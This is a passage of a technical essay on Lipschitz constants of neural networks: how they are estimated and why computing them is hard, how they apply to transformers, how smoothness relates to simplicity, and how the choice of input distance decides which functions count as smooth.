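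For ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, the lower and upper estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. To check for much steeper regions away from the training images, Khromov and Singh selected the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for a related network, ResNet18, and computed the norms at a million weighted averages of those images. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the lower estimate is much closer to the effective Lipschitz constant, their term for the constant in and around the region where the data lie.

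That is good evidence about typical images and their mixtures, but it cannot rule out a steep region elsewhere. For example, sampling only the training inputs would miss the steep regions of A(x) + 5 sin²(πx). This function passes through the same three training points as fit A, and the added term has zero slope at every whole number. The function's steepest slope at a training input is therefore 1, as for fit A, but at x = 0.25 its slope is 1 + 5π, or about 16.7. Scaman and Virmaux found a milder case in their ten-layer network, where the largest norm at a data point was 10.0 and the grid search found 17.1.

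Sampling also takes a lot of computation. The Jacobian of a full-size image classifier is a matrix of 1,000 by 150,528 numbers, and Khromov and Singh calculate that evaluating it at all 1.2 million training images would take nearly as much computation as training the network. They used 200,000 images for ResNet50.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

The remaining option is to compute K exactly. Within a region of inputs where the same ReLUs are on, the network is linear and has a single Jacobian, so checking every region would give K. But there can be too many regions to check. A layer of 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and although low-dimensional inputs can produce only a small share of them, that share grows quickly with the input dimension.

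Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. A fast algorithm that worked for every such network would therefore yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Their proof constructs networks for which finding the steepest on-off pattern amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from Euclidean distance to every Lₚ distance, including the largest-change distance and the sum of absolute changes.

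For ReLU networks with three layers of weights, even approximating the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that this holds for approximation to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs, and later work extended the result to any factor. The reason is that such an approximation could be used to decide whether a two-layer network without biases ever has a positive output, which is itself NP-hard. Passing that network's output through one more ReLU gives a new network. If the original output is never positive, the new network outputs 0 everywhere and its constant is 0. Otherwise, the new network outputs 0 when its input is 0 and a positive number for some other input, so its constant is positive. An estimate within any finite factor of the true constant must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would distinguish the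 two.

The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for networks with very few inputs. A network with ℓ layers of weights, n units per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. With two layers, 100 hidden units and two inputs, that is about 10,000 regions, which a computer can check one by one. With ten inputs, it is about 10²⁰. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do much better than this enumeration in general. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that the same is true of two-layer networks restricted to convex functions when distance is Euclidean. They report that an AI system independently found a proof of the central result.

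These theorems are about the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. Exact algorithms exist, including one by Jordan and Dimakis, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Self-attention has no finite constant

The product bound assumes that every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, break this assumption. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each stored as a list of numbers. In self-attention, each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens. Dot products measure how well one token's numbers match another's, and a softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

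*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention is not K-Lipschitz for any K if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. The argument is easiest to follow with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and with learned matrices that are all 1. The token at 0 has a dot product of 0 with every token, so all three weights are 1/3 and its output is the mean, which is 0. If that token increases slightly, its dot product with s becomes positive and its dot product with −s becomes negative, so weight moves from −s to s. A larger s makes the weight move faster and makes each shift in weight change the output more.

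The slope at 0 is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, or (2s² + 1)/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10, and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be any number, the slope has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues prove the same for lists of numbers, for any nonzero learned matrices, and for every Lₚ norm with p ≥ 1.

The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a mild condition, because a real model has a finite set of possible inputs. But the constant may still be huge. A 2024 bound on it by Castin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues review, grows with the square of the largest allowed input and roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

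More recent bounds also use the attention weights. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) describes a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues. The bound's main term contains the Jacobian of the softmax, which is close to zero when nearly all the weight is on one token. A layer that attends sharply to single tokens can therefore have a much lower local bound than one computed from its weight matrices alone.

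### Transformers with a limit built in

Another approach is to change the attention operation. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and made two of the learned matrices equal. The resulting "L2 self-attention" is Lipschitz on all inputs, although their bound on its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

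Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in one token, the query, when the rest of the text is fixed. Each attention layer multiplies an attention average by a small number η and subtracts the result from the query. This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function. When each token is a single number, the slope of the step is 1 minus η times a variance, the same kind of variance that makes ordinary attention steep. The slope stays between −1 and 1 if η is at most 2 divided by the largest value the variance can take. The permitted η depends on the size of the inputs, so the guarantee holds on a bounded domain.

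Even with this limit, the design is expressive enough to be useful in principle. Furuya and colleagues prove that such transformers, with an added linear step at each end, can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the surrounding text, for any chosen C. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound stayed below a chosen limit throughout training, by capping the norms of the weight matrices after every step. They replaced ordinary skip connections, which can double the bound at every layer, with a weighted average of each block's input and output. They also removed layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, so that every operation would be Lipschitz. They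 first bounded how large the numbers inside the network could become, then used those limits to bound each attention layer.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may not have been well tuned. On web text, however, a 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required looser caps on the weights, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

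That figure probably reflects the bounding method more than the model. Newhouse and colleagues multiplied and added bounds for the separate parts, as in the product bound, and left tighter methods to future work. They also recorded the largest number anywhere inside each model while it processed 393,000 tokens, which was 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline and 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴.

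## Why low sensitivity to inputs is counted as simplicity

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function can get. The best argument for counting low sensitivity as simplicity is that there are far fewer functions with a small Lipschitz constant than with a large one, if outputs that differ by less than some tolerance count as the same. Picking out one of them therefore takes less information. This argument applies to whole collections of functions, and an individual steep function can still be simple. For example, the line 1000x is very steep, but its formula is five characters long.

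### Counting functions at a fixed resolution

Take the K-Lipschitz functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that equal 0 at x = 0, and suppose that an error of ε in the output doesn't matter. Divide the interval into steps of width ε/K, so that a K-Lipschitz function can change by at most ε in one step. Consider the zigzags that start at 0 and rise or fall by ε in a straight line over each step.

For any K-Lipschitz function f, some zigzag stays within ε of f everywhere. At each step, this zigzag goes up if f's value at the end of the step is at or above the zigzag's current height, and down otherwise. That value is at most 2ε from the current height, so moving ε towards it leaves a gap of at most ε. Within a step, the zigzag is as steep as f can be, so the difference between them never changes direction and stays between its values at the start and end of the step.

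The zigzag has K/ε steps, each up or down, so K/ε bits describe f to within ε. For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 zigzags. For K = 32, which is close to the constant of fit B, and the same ε, it is 320 bits, enough to distinguish about 2 × 10⁹⁶ zigzags.

No other code can use far fewer bits. The zigzags are K-Lipschitz, and any two of them are 2ε apart at the end of the first step where they differ, so no single approximation can be closer than ε to both. Any accuracy finer than ε therefore needs at least K/ε bits. Mathematicians call the minimum number of bits needed for a given accuracy the metric entropy of the class. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov wrote the classic paper on it in 1959, and Vosburg (1966) studied the Lipschitz case in *Metric entropy of certain classes of Lipschitz functions*.

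The number of bits needed to describe a K-Lipschitz function grows very fast with the number of inputs. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves a general lower bound by filling the input space with small hat-shaped bumps, each pointing up or down. If each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any one input, there is room for (K/2ε)ᵈ bumps of height ε. Describing the function with error below ε therefore takes at least (K/2ε)ᵈ bits. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 25 bits for two inputs and nearly 10 million for ten. Doubling K multiplies this bound by 2ᵈ.

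*Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) gives an upper bound on the number of bits by covering the input space with balls of radius ε/8K and recording a rounded output at the centre of each. The Lipschitz condition keeps the function close to the recorded value throughout each ball. For a fixed number of inputs d, the bound is on the order of (K/ε)ᵈ bits, up to a logarithmic factor.

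For images, these numbers are useful only for comparing one K with another. With 3,072 inputs, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 10²¹⁴⁷ bits, so a 1-Lipschitz image classifier could still be extremely complicated. The count gives enough bits to describe any K-Lipschitz function, but some of these functions need far fewer.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor measure

A family of functions can have few parameters and still fit every possible labelling of some sets of inputs, so parameter count is an unreliable alternative measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a standard example, the family sin(αx), which has one parameter. If the label is the sign of the output, some α reproduces any labels assigned to any finite number of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For the labels minus, plus, minus, α = 1011π works, because the values of αx are 101.1π, 10.11π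 and 1.011π, where the sine is negative, positive and negative. In general, α can be found by adding 10ⁱ to 1 for every input 10⁻ⁱ labelled minus, then multiplying the total by π.

Statisticians measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The class sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, even though it has only one parameter.

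This flexibility requires steep functions. The Lipschitz constant of sin(αx) is |α|, which is about 3,176 in the example, and the largest α the recipe needs grows about tenfold with every extra input. Limiting α, and hence K, makes the capacity finite. If α is at most A, the sine changes sign at most A/π times between 0 and 1, so the family cannot give alternating labels to more than about A/π + 1 inputs in that range.

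Something similar happens with networks. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) proves that a ReLU network at most nine units wide, with no weight larger than 1, can approximate cos(ax) to any chosen accuracy. The required depth grows only logarithmically in a, so doubling a doubles the function's Lipschitz constant but adds at most a fixed number of layers.

A function with many parameters can be simple. In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy measurements of a step from −1 to 1. A model of order D uses the frequencies 1 to D and has 2D + 1 coefficients, which they drew from a bell-shaped distribution. For each model they calculated the evidence, which is the probability that coefficients drawn at random would produce the observed data. When the coefficients had the same typical size at every frequency, the evidence was highest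 at about D = 6 and was lower for larger models. When the variance of the coefficients fell with the cube of the frequency, the evidence stayed level as D grew, once the model was complex enough, and the predictions hardly changed.

The reason is the steepness of the random functions. If their overall size is held fixed, going from 6 to 500 frequencies multiplies their mean squared slope by more than 6,000 when all coefficients have the same typical size, but by less than 3 when the coefficients' variances fall with the cube of the frequency. Rasmussen and Ghahramani conclude that we should measure the complexity of functions "rather than of the machinery used to implement them".

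They then kept 200 frequencies and varied the exponent that set how quickly the variances fell. The evidence was highest when the exponent was about 3, which they describe as "borderline smooth". Larger exponents give smoother functions but had lower evidence. Occam's razor therefore favoured an intermediate amount of smoothness here, which is unsurprising because the data came from a step function.

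### Robustness as an assumption about images

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, defend low sensitivity on other grounds. They begin with the Bayesian version of Occam's razor that Rasmussen and Ghahramani used. A larger model can fit more datasets, so it must spread its probability over more of them and should give less to the one observed. This reasoning favours small networks, but among the networks they compared, the one that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the training data.

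They suggest grouping functions by sensitivity and giving less sensitive ones a higher prior probability, meaning the probability assigned before seeing the data. They argue that for natural images, it is extremely difficult to justify a prior on the number of parameters or on the length of the shortest description, and much easier to justify the claim that small changes to an image don't change its true classification. This seems right, because anyone can alter a few pixels and check that the picture still shows a dog, but nobody knows how long the shortest program for recognising dogs is.

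But this argument barely depends on simplicity. It relies on a fact about pictures, so it would be just as strong if robust functions were long and intricate. It also applies only to tasks where that fact holds, and Novak and colleagues warn against extending it to problems such as weather forecasting.

A function's simplicity also depends on its domain. Between −0.01 and 0.01, x³ sin(x) is almost indistinguishable from 0, even though its formula looks more complicated than x. It never exceeds 10⁻⁸ there, and its Lipschitz constant is about 0.000004, compared with 1 for x. Over all real numbers, x still has a constant of 1, but x³ sin(x) has no finite Lipschitz constant. Similarly, which of two networks is simpler could depend on whether they are compared near real images or over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise.

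### Worst-case and average sensitivity

This is one reason to average sensitivity over data instead of taking the worst case. Two such averages are common, and both use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Novak and colleagues use the average Jacobian norm, which is the mean Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over a set of test inputs and doesn't require labels. The Frobenius norm describes the response to random noise. If we add independent noise with a small variance v to every input number, the expected squared change in the output is about v times the squared norm. The spectral norm describes the response to the input change of a given length that alters the output most.

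*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) introduces geometric complexity, the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, taken over a dataset that is usually the training set. For a linear function Ax + b, it is the sum of the squared entries of A, whatever the data. Geometric complexity measures the function that training found. Dherin and colleagues object that parameter counts and the VC dimension instead measure an entire class of functions.

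A Lipschitz bound limits geometric complexity. For a network with d inputs and k logits, the Jacobian J is a k × d matrix. It stretches perpendicular input directions by different factors, called singular values, of which at most min(k, d) are nonzero. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of these factors, and the spectral norm is the largest factor. A sum of at most min(k, d) squares is at most min(k, d) times the largest square, and by the gradient rule the spectral norm is at most K. At every input, therefore,

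‖J‖²_F ≤ min(k, d) ‖J‖₂² ≤ min(k, d) K².

The same limit applies to the average over the data, so geometric complexity is at most min(k, d) K². For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten logits, the limit is 10K². The function Kx, with d inputs and d outputs, reaches the limit because it stretches every direction by K.

Geometric complexity does not give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Dherin and colleagues note that a network can have low geometric complexity and a high Lipschitz constant if it is steep only where there are no data. For example, A(x) + 5 sin²(πx) is much steeper than fit A between the training inputs but has the same geometric complexity over them.

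An average such as geometric complexity can be calculated exactly for a given network and dataset, while the Lipschitz constant K usually has to be bounded. But the counting argument does not work for geometric complexity. Limiting the slopes at finitely many inputs does not restrict the function between them, so no finite number of approximations covers all the functions that meet the limit.

Dherin and colleagues offer a geometrical reason instead. They trained a large network on ten points from a parabola and observed that its graph seemed to stay as short as possible for the level of training error reached. When slopes are small, minimising the length of a graph is nearly the same as minimising the integral of the squared slope. Geometric complexity averages the squared slope over the data rather than integrating it. In the three-point example, fit A has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope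 0 after that, so the integral of its squared slope from 0 to 3 is 1. For fit B, the integral is about 1,481. Fit A has the smallest possible value because it joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and a straight line is the shortest path between two points.

### Smooth functions with long descriptions

Description length is probably the main alternative to smoothness as a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it with compression methods.

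Given K and ε, the zigzag code reproduces any of the functions counted earlier to within ε, using a short decoding program and K/ε bits. A function of one input with a small K/ε therefore has a short approximate description, but a large K/ε does not imply a long one. Four cases show how much sensitivity and description length can diverge.

| Function | Exact description | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
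| 1000x | short formula | 1,000 |
| 0.001 sin(1000x) | short formula | 1 |
| Random table: 0 or 0.000001 at each of 1,000 inputs spaced 0.001 apart, joined by straight lines | about 1,000 bits | 0.001 |
| Parity of n bits | short rule | 1 |

For 1000x and ε = 0.1, the zigzag code uses 10,000 bits per unit of input, far more than it takes to write down the formula, so the Lipschitz constant greatly overstates how complicated this function is.

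The function 0.001 sin(1000x) has the same constant as fit A, although it completes about 477 waves between 0 and 3. Fit B completes only three waves over that range but has a constant of about 32. A sine wave's constant is its angular frequency times its height, and the waves of 0.001 sin(1000x) are only a thousandth high.

The random table is the smoothest of the four but has the longest description. It looks simple only if differences of a millionth don't matter, in which case it is the same as the constant 0. Smoothness can therefore stand in for simplicity only at a stated resolution, so the counting argument has to keep its tolerance ε.

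The parity function is 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so no function of n bits is more sensitive. Yet its Lipschitz constant is only 1 when the distance between inputs is the number of bits that differ. Every non-constant function from bits to a single bit has the same constant, since some pair of inputs one flip apart must have different outputs. The Lipschitz constant measures only the worst case, so it cannot distinguish parity from a function that just returns the first bit.

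Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all inputs. For seven-bit inputs, it is 7 for parity, 1 for the function that returns the first bit, and about 3.5 for a typical random table. Parity is thus about twice as sensitive as a typical random table, so it counts as more complex by this measure, even though its rule fits in one sentence and a random table needs 128 bits.

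### Which kind of simplicity networks favour

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strongly real networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. They used functions that map seven bits to one (there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸). They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's description length, C, by applying a Lempel–Ziv compression measure to its list of 128 outputs.

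The number of functions with description length C grows roughly as 2ᶜ, but the probability that the network produced any particular one fell roughly as 2⁻ᶜ. These effects nearly cancelled, so the network produced simple and complex functions about equally often, whereas choosing a function uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. Simple functions were still far more likely than average, the simplest by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this did not offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did much worse on the other 64 than networks with the stronger bias when the target function was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets. Because the two groups of networks differed only in the spread of their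 initial weights, the experiment is better evidence for the importance of this bias than the fact that networks often find simple functions.

The experiment measured description length, so it supports a preference for smoothness only if functions with short descriptions also tend to be smooth. The earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reviews evidence that this is usually true for functions of bits. Sensitivity correlated with other measures of complexity, and networks with random parameters computed functions that were much less sensitive than functions chosen at random. Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are usually used to argue for smoothness.

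Some short rules are also difficult for networks, which suggests that a short description alone does not make a function easy for a network to produce. A network trained on parity could do worse than chance on the inputs it had not seen. With five input bits, the output list 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 100 million random draws, although it is very easy to compress. That function is 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal, so it is a parity of two bits with the outputs swapped.

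Description length also depends on the encoding, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, and a suitable encoding can give any chosen function a short description. Changing from one universal computer to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for functions that can be written down in 128 bits, that constant can be larger than all the differences of interest. A Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on a programming language, but it does depend on how distance is measured.

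### Rescaled logits and margins

Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 100 divides their Lipschitz constant K by 100 and their geometric complexity by 10,000, but changes no predicted label. Rescaling can bring K as close to zero as we like for any classifier with Lipschitz logits, so a small K alone doesn't show how complicated the predicted labels are.

The sine family has the same loophole. Limiting α made its capacity finite only because the waves all had height 1. The function sin(αx)/α has the same signs as sin(αx) for any positive α, but its Lipschitz constant is always 1. So if the height can vary, limiting K still leaves the capacity infinite.

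The remedy is to compare K with the margin. When the sign of a single score determines the label, the margin is the score's distance from 0. Suppose a K-Lipschitz score gives alternating labels to a row of inputs between 0 and 1, each with a margin of at least m. The score must change by at least 2m between neighbouring inputs, so they must be at least 2m/K apart, and there can be at most K/(2m) + 1 of them. With K = 10 and m = 0.5, that is 11 inputs. Dividing the score by 100 divides both K and m by 100, so the limit is still 11. This is the earlier counting argument with the margin in place of the tolerance ε.

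With several classes, the margin m is the largest logit minus the second largest. If the logit vector moves by a distance of 1, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2, which happens when one rises by 1/√2 and the other falls by the same amount. The difference between any two logits is therefore √2·K-Lipschitz, so the predicted class cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·K) of the input. For K = 10 and m = 2, this distance is about 0.14. Dividing all the logits by 100 reduces K to 0.1 and m to 0.02 but leaves the distance unchanged.

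Rescaling the logits does change the probabilities. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 gives the winner a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 0.05 gives it 51.2%. A training loss that rewards confident correct answers therefore discourages very small logits, which counteracts the pressure from a penalty on K to shrink them.

The two averages can even move in opposite directions. Consider a two-class network with a single input x, where the first class's logit exceeds the second's by x. At x = 1, the slope of the first class's probability is about 0.2. Multiplying the logits by ten changes no predicted label and makes the logit difference ten times steeper, but the probability is now so close to 1 that its slope falls to about 0.0005. Geometric complexity rises a hundredfold, while the Jacobian norm of the probabilities at that input falls by a factor of more than 400.

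In regression, the labels fix the scale of the output. Dividing fit A by 100 would give 0.01 at x = 1, where the label is 1, so the function would no longer fit the data. K can therefore be used to compare two functions that both fit the labels. For a classifier, the corresponding quantity is m/K, which is a distance between inputs, so its meaning depends on how that distance is measured.

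## How the choice of distance decides what counts as smooth

A preference for a small Lipschitz constant selects a function only after someone has chosen a distance between inputs, and a different distance can reverse the ranking of fit A and fit B. On the number line, fit A has a constant of 1 and fit B, written B(x), has one of about 32.4. Suppose the learner measures the distance between two inputs as

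|x₁ − x₂| + |B(x₁) − B(x₂)|.

This is a distance in the mathematical sense because it is symmetric, it is zero only when the inputs are equal, and a detour through a third input never makes it shorter. Fit B's constant is now 32.4/33.4, or about 0.97. Fit A's is still 1, because some pairs of inputs on either side of a wave crest have the same value of B, and for those pairs the new distance equals the old one. A learner that used this distance would prefer fit B.

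The usual distances also build in assumptions, though this one looks rigged because its formula contains fit B. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed Lipschitz bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that both robustness and proofs of it require "committing to what 'small' means".

### Units

Multiplying every input by c divides the Lipschitz constant K by c, because the outputs stay the same while the distances between inputs grow by a factor of c. Storing an image's colour values as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 therefore divides every constant by 255. A fixed limit on K can be too strict in one unit and restrict almost nothing in another. Rosca and colleagues found that a limit of 1 gave a poor fit to a small two-dimensional dataset until they rescaled the data or raised the limit to 10.

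Scaling all the inputs by the same factor doesn't change how functions rank by steepness, but scaling only some of them can. Suppose the mango shopper has eaten a bad mango with colour 0 and softness 0, and a good one with colour 1 and softness 1. The shopper wants a linear score that is 0 for the bad mango and 1 for the good one. The least steep such score is (colour + softness)/2, which gives 0.5 to a new mango with colour 1 and softness 0.

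If the shopper records softness from 0 to 10 instead, the least steep score becomes (colour + 10 × softness)/101, which gives the same mango about 0.01. If colour is on the 0 to 10 scale instead, the mango gets about 0.99. The three cases differ only in their units. Practitioners often rescale each input to have the same spread, but this still assumes that a typical difference in colour matters as much as a typical difference in softness.

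### Coordinates and "grue"

More general changes of coordinates can turn a wavy function into a straight one. Take two inputs, x and y, and define z = y + 5 sin(2πx). Given x, each of y and z determines the other, so the pairs (x, y) and (x, z) carry the same information. With Euclidean distance on (x, y), the function y has Lipschitz constant 1 and z has Lipschitz constant 31.4. With Euclidean distance on (x, z), the two constants swap, because y is now the wavy function z − 5 sin(2πx).

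The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green".

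Whether the green or the grue hypothesis is smoother depends on how the colors are coded as numbers, so a preference for smoothness doesn't settle which to choose. If green is 0 and blue is 1, the green hypothesis is a constant function of the examination date and the grue hypothesis jumps. Coding grue as 0 and bleen as 1 reverses this.

The parallel is only partial, because renaming the inputs does not change a Lipschitz constant if the distances between them stay the same. A learner could describe inputs by (x, z) and still measure distance in (x, y). The constants change only if the learner applies the Euclidean formula to (x, z). Also, if two distances never differ by more than a factor of two, neither do the constants they give, so people who roughly agree about distance will roughly agree about how smooth a function is.

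There can also be evidence about which distance suits a task, because we can change some inputs slightly and check whether their labels change. By contrast, no observation made before Goodman's date can favour green over grue in this way. A follower of Goodman could reply that the checks cover only the inputs tried, and that applying their result to new inputs is another induction. That seems right, but a proposed distance can still fail such a check today.

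### Pixel distance and what a picture shows

For images, the usual Euclidean distance between lists of pixel values often fails the check. If black is 0 and white is 1, an image of a vertical white stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background shows why. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. This moves the image by √40, or about 6.3, though it still shows the same stroke. The extreme case is a CIFAR-10-sized image of black and white stripes one pixel wide. A one-pixel shift across the stripes changes all 3,072 numbers by 1 and moves the image by about 55, the largest possible distance between two such images.

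Smaller changes can alter what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a Euclidean distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. They also replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. That edit had a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length was invisible.

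No single radius around the 3 can include the harmless shift and exclude the 5. As the argument about margins showed, a K-Lipschitz classifier with margin m cannot change its answer within a distance of m/(√2·K). If that distance is more than 4.5, the classifier must also call the 5 a 3, but if it is less, the guarantee doesn't cover the harmless shift, which has a distance of 6.3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any distance under which some image with the same label is farther away than one with a different label.

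### Networks that ignore changes that matter

Researchers usually worry that networks are too sensitive, because tiny changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that networks are also too insensitive. They built an image classifier that discards no information until its final step, so they could run it backwards. It outputs 1,000 logits, one for each class, and a long list of numbers that the classification ignores. They took the logits from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and computed the image that would produce both. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first.

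Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary network, ResNet152, when they used gradient descent to search for such images. They attributed it partly to the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for using more of the evidence in an image than it needs to get the training labels right. A limit on K would not help, because a function whose output stays the same under a change is perfectly smooth in that direction.

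Training for robustness can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes missed more edits that changed the correct label than ordinary classifiers did. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with labels from 40 people. Their automatic method took a digit, found the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. When the edits changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, and five robust networks did so 8% to 27% of the time.

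Another network was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically edited digits, its labels matched the original ones 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit. A limit of 0.4 is large enough to let a black pixel become mid-grey, but Tramèr and colleagues found some extra vulnerability to such edits even in networks trained with limits below 0.1.

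They suggest that such networks rely on features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this collection, even after changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Randomly shifting and rotating the training images made the networks agree with people more often, though networks trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

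Later work found the same insensitivity in larger image classifiers. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that would have changed the network's confidence. The final image looked like a terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Its confidence also stayed high along the whole straight line between the two images. The method also worked on a network trained for robustness.

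Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. By one measure of dimension, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. Because each search starts from different noise, the high figure mainly shows that almost any noise image is close to one the classifier confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets of such images, but even the best were far above the figure for photographs. Robust networks are also less confident, typically 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold may account for some of the difference between networks.

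These results fit together if robust training removes some unwanted sensitivity in pixel distance but doesn't teach a network which changes matter to people.

### Modular addition

Addition modulo p is a cleaner example because the target function is known exactly. The answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 61, 60 + 0 gives 60, but 60 + 1 gives 0. If a, b and the answer are points on the number line, increasing b from 0 to 1 moves the answer by 60, so the Lipschitz constant is 60.

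Now place the numbers 0 to 60 evenly round a circle, so that 60 is next to 0. The number a has angle α = 2πa/61, b has angle β = 2πb/61, and the answer has angle α + β. If the angles change by Δα and Δβ, the answer's angle changes by Δα + Δβ, and

|Δα + Δβ| ≤ √2 × √(Δα² + Δβ²).

The function is therefore √2-Lipschitz in the two angles, provided the answer is also placed on a circle. Otherwise the answer would still jump from 60 to 0.

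A third option is the one-hot code, a list of 61 numbers with a 1 in the position for the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else. Any two different codes are √2 apart, so 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 40. If changing one of the two inputs changes the answer, the input pair and the output both move by √2, a ratio of 1. If both inputs change, the ratio is at most 0.71. Every non-constant function of a and b therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, as did every non-constant function from bits to a single bit. The table compares addition with two other functions, using straight-line distances.

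| Code for inputs and answer | Return a | a + b modulo 61 | Random table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | 1 | 60 | about 60 |
| Circle | 1 | about 1.41 | about 19 |
| One-hot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

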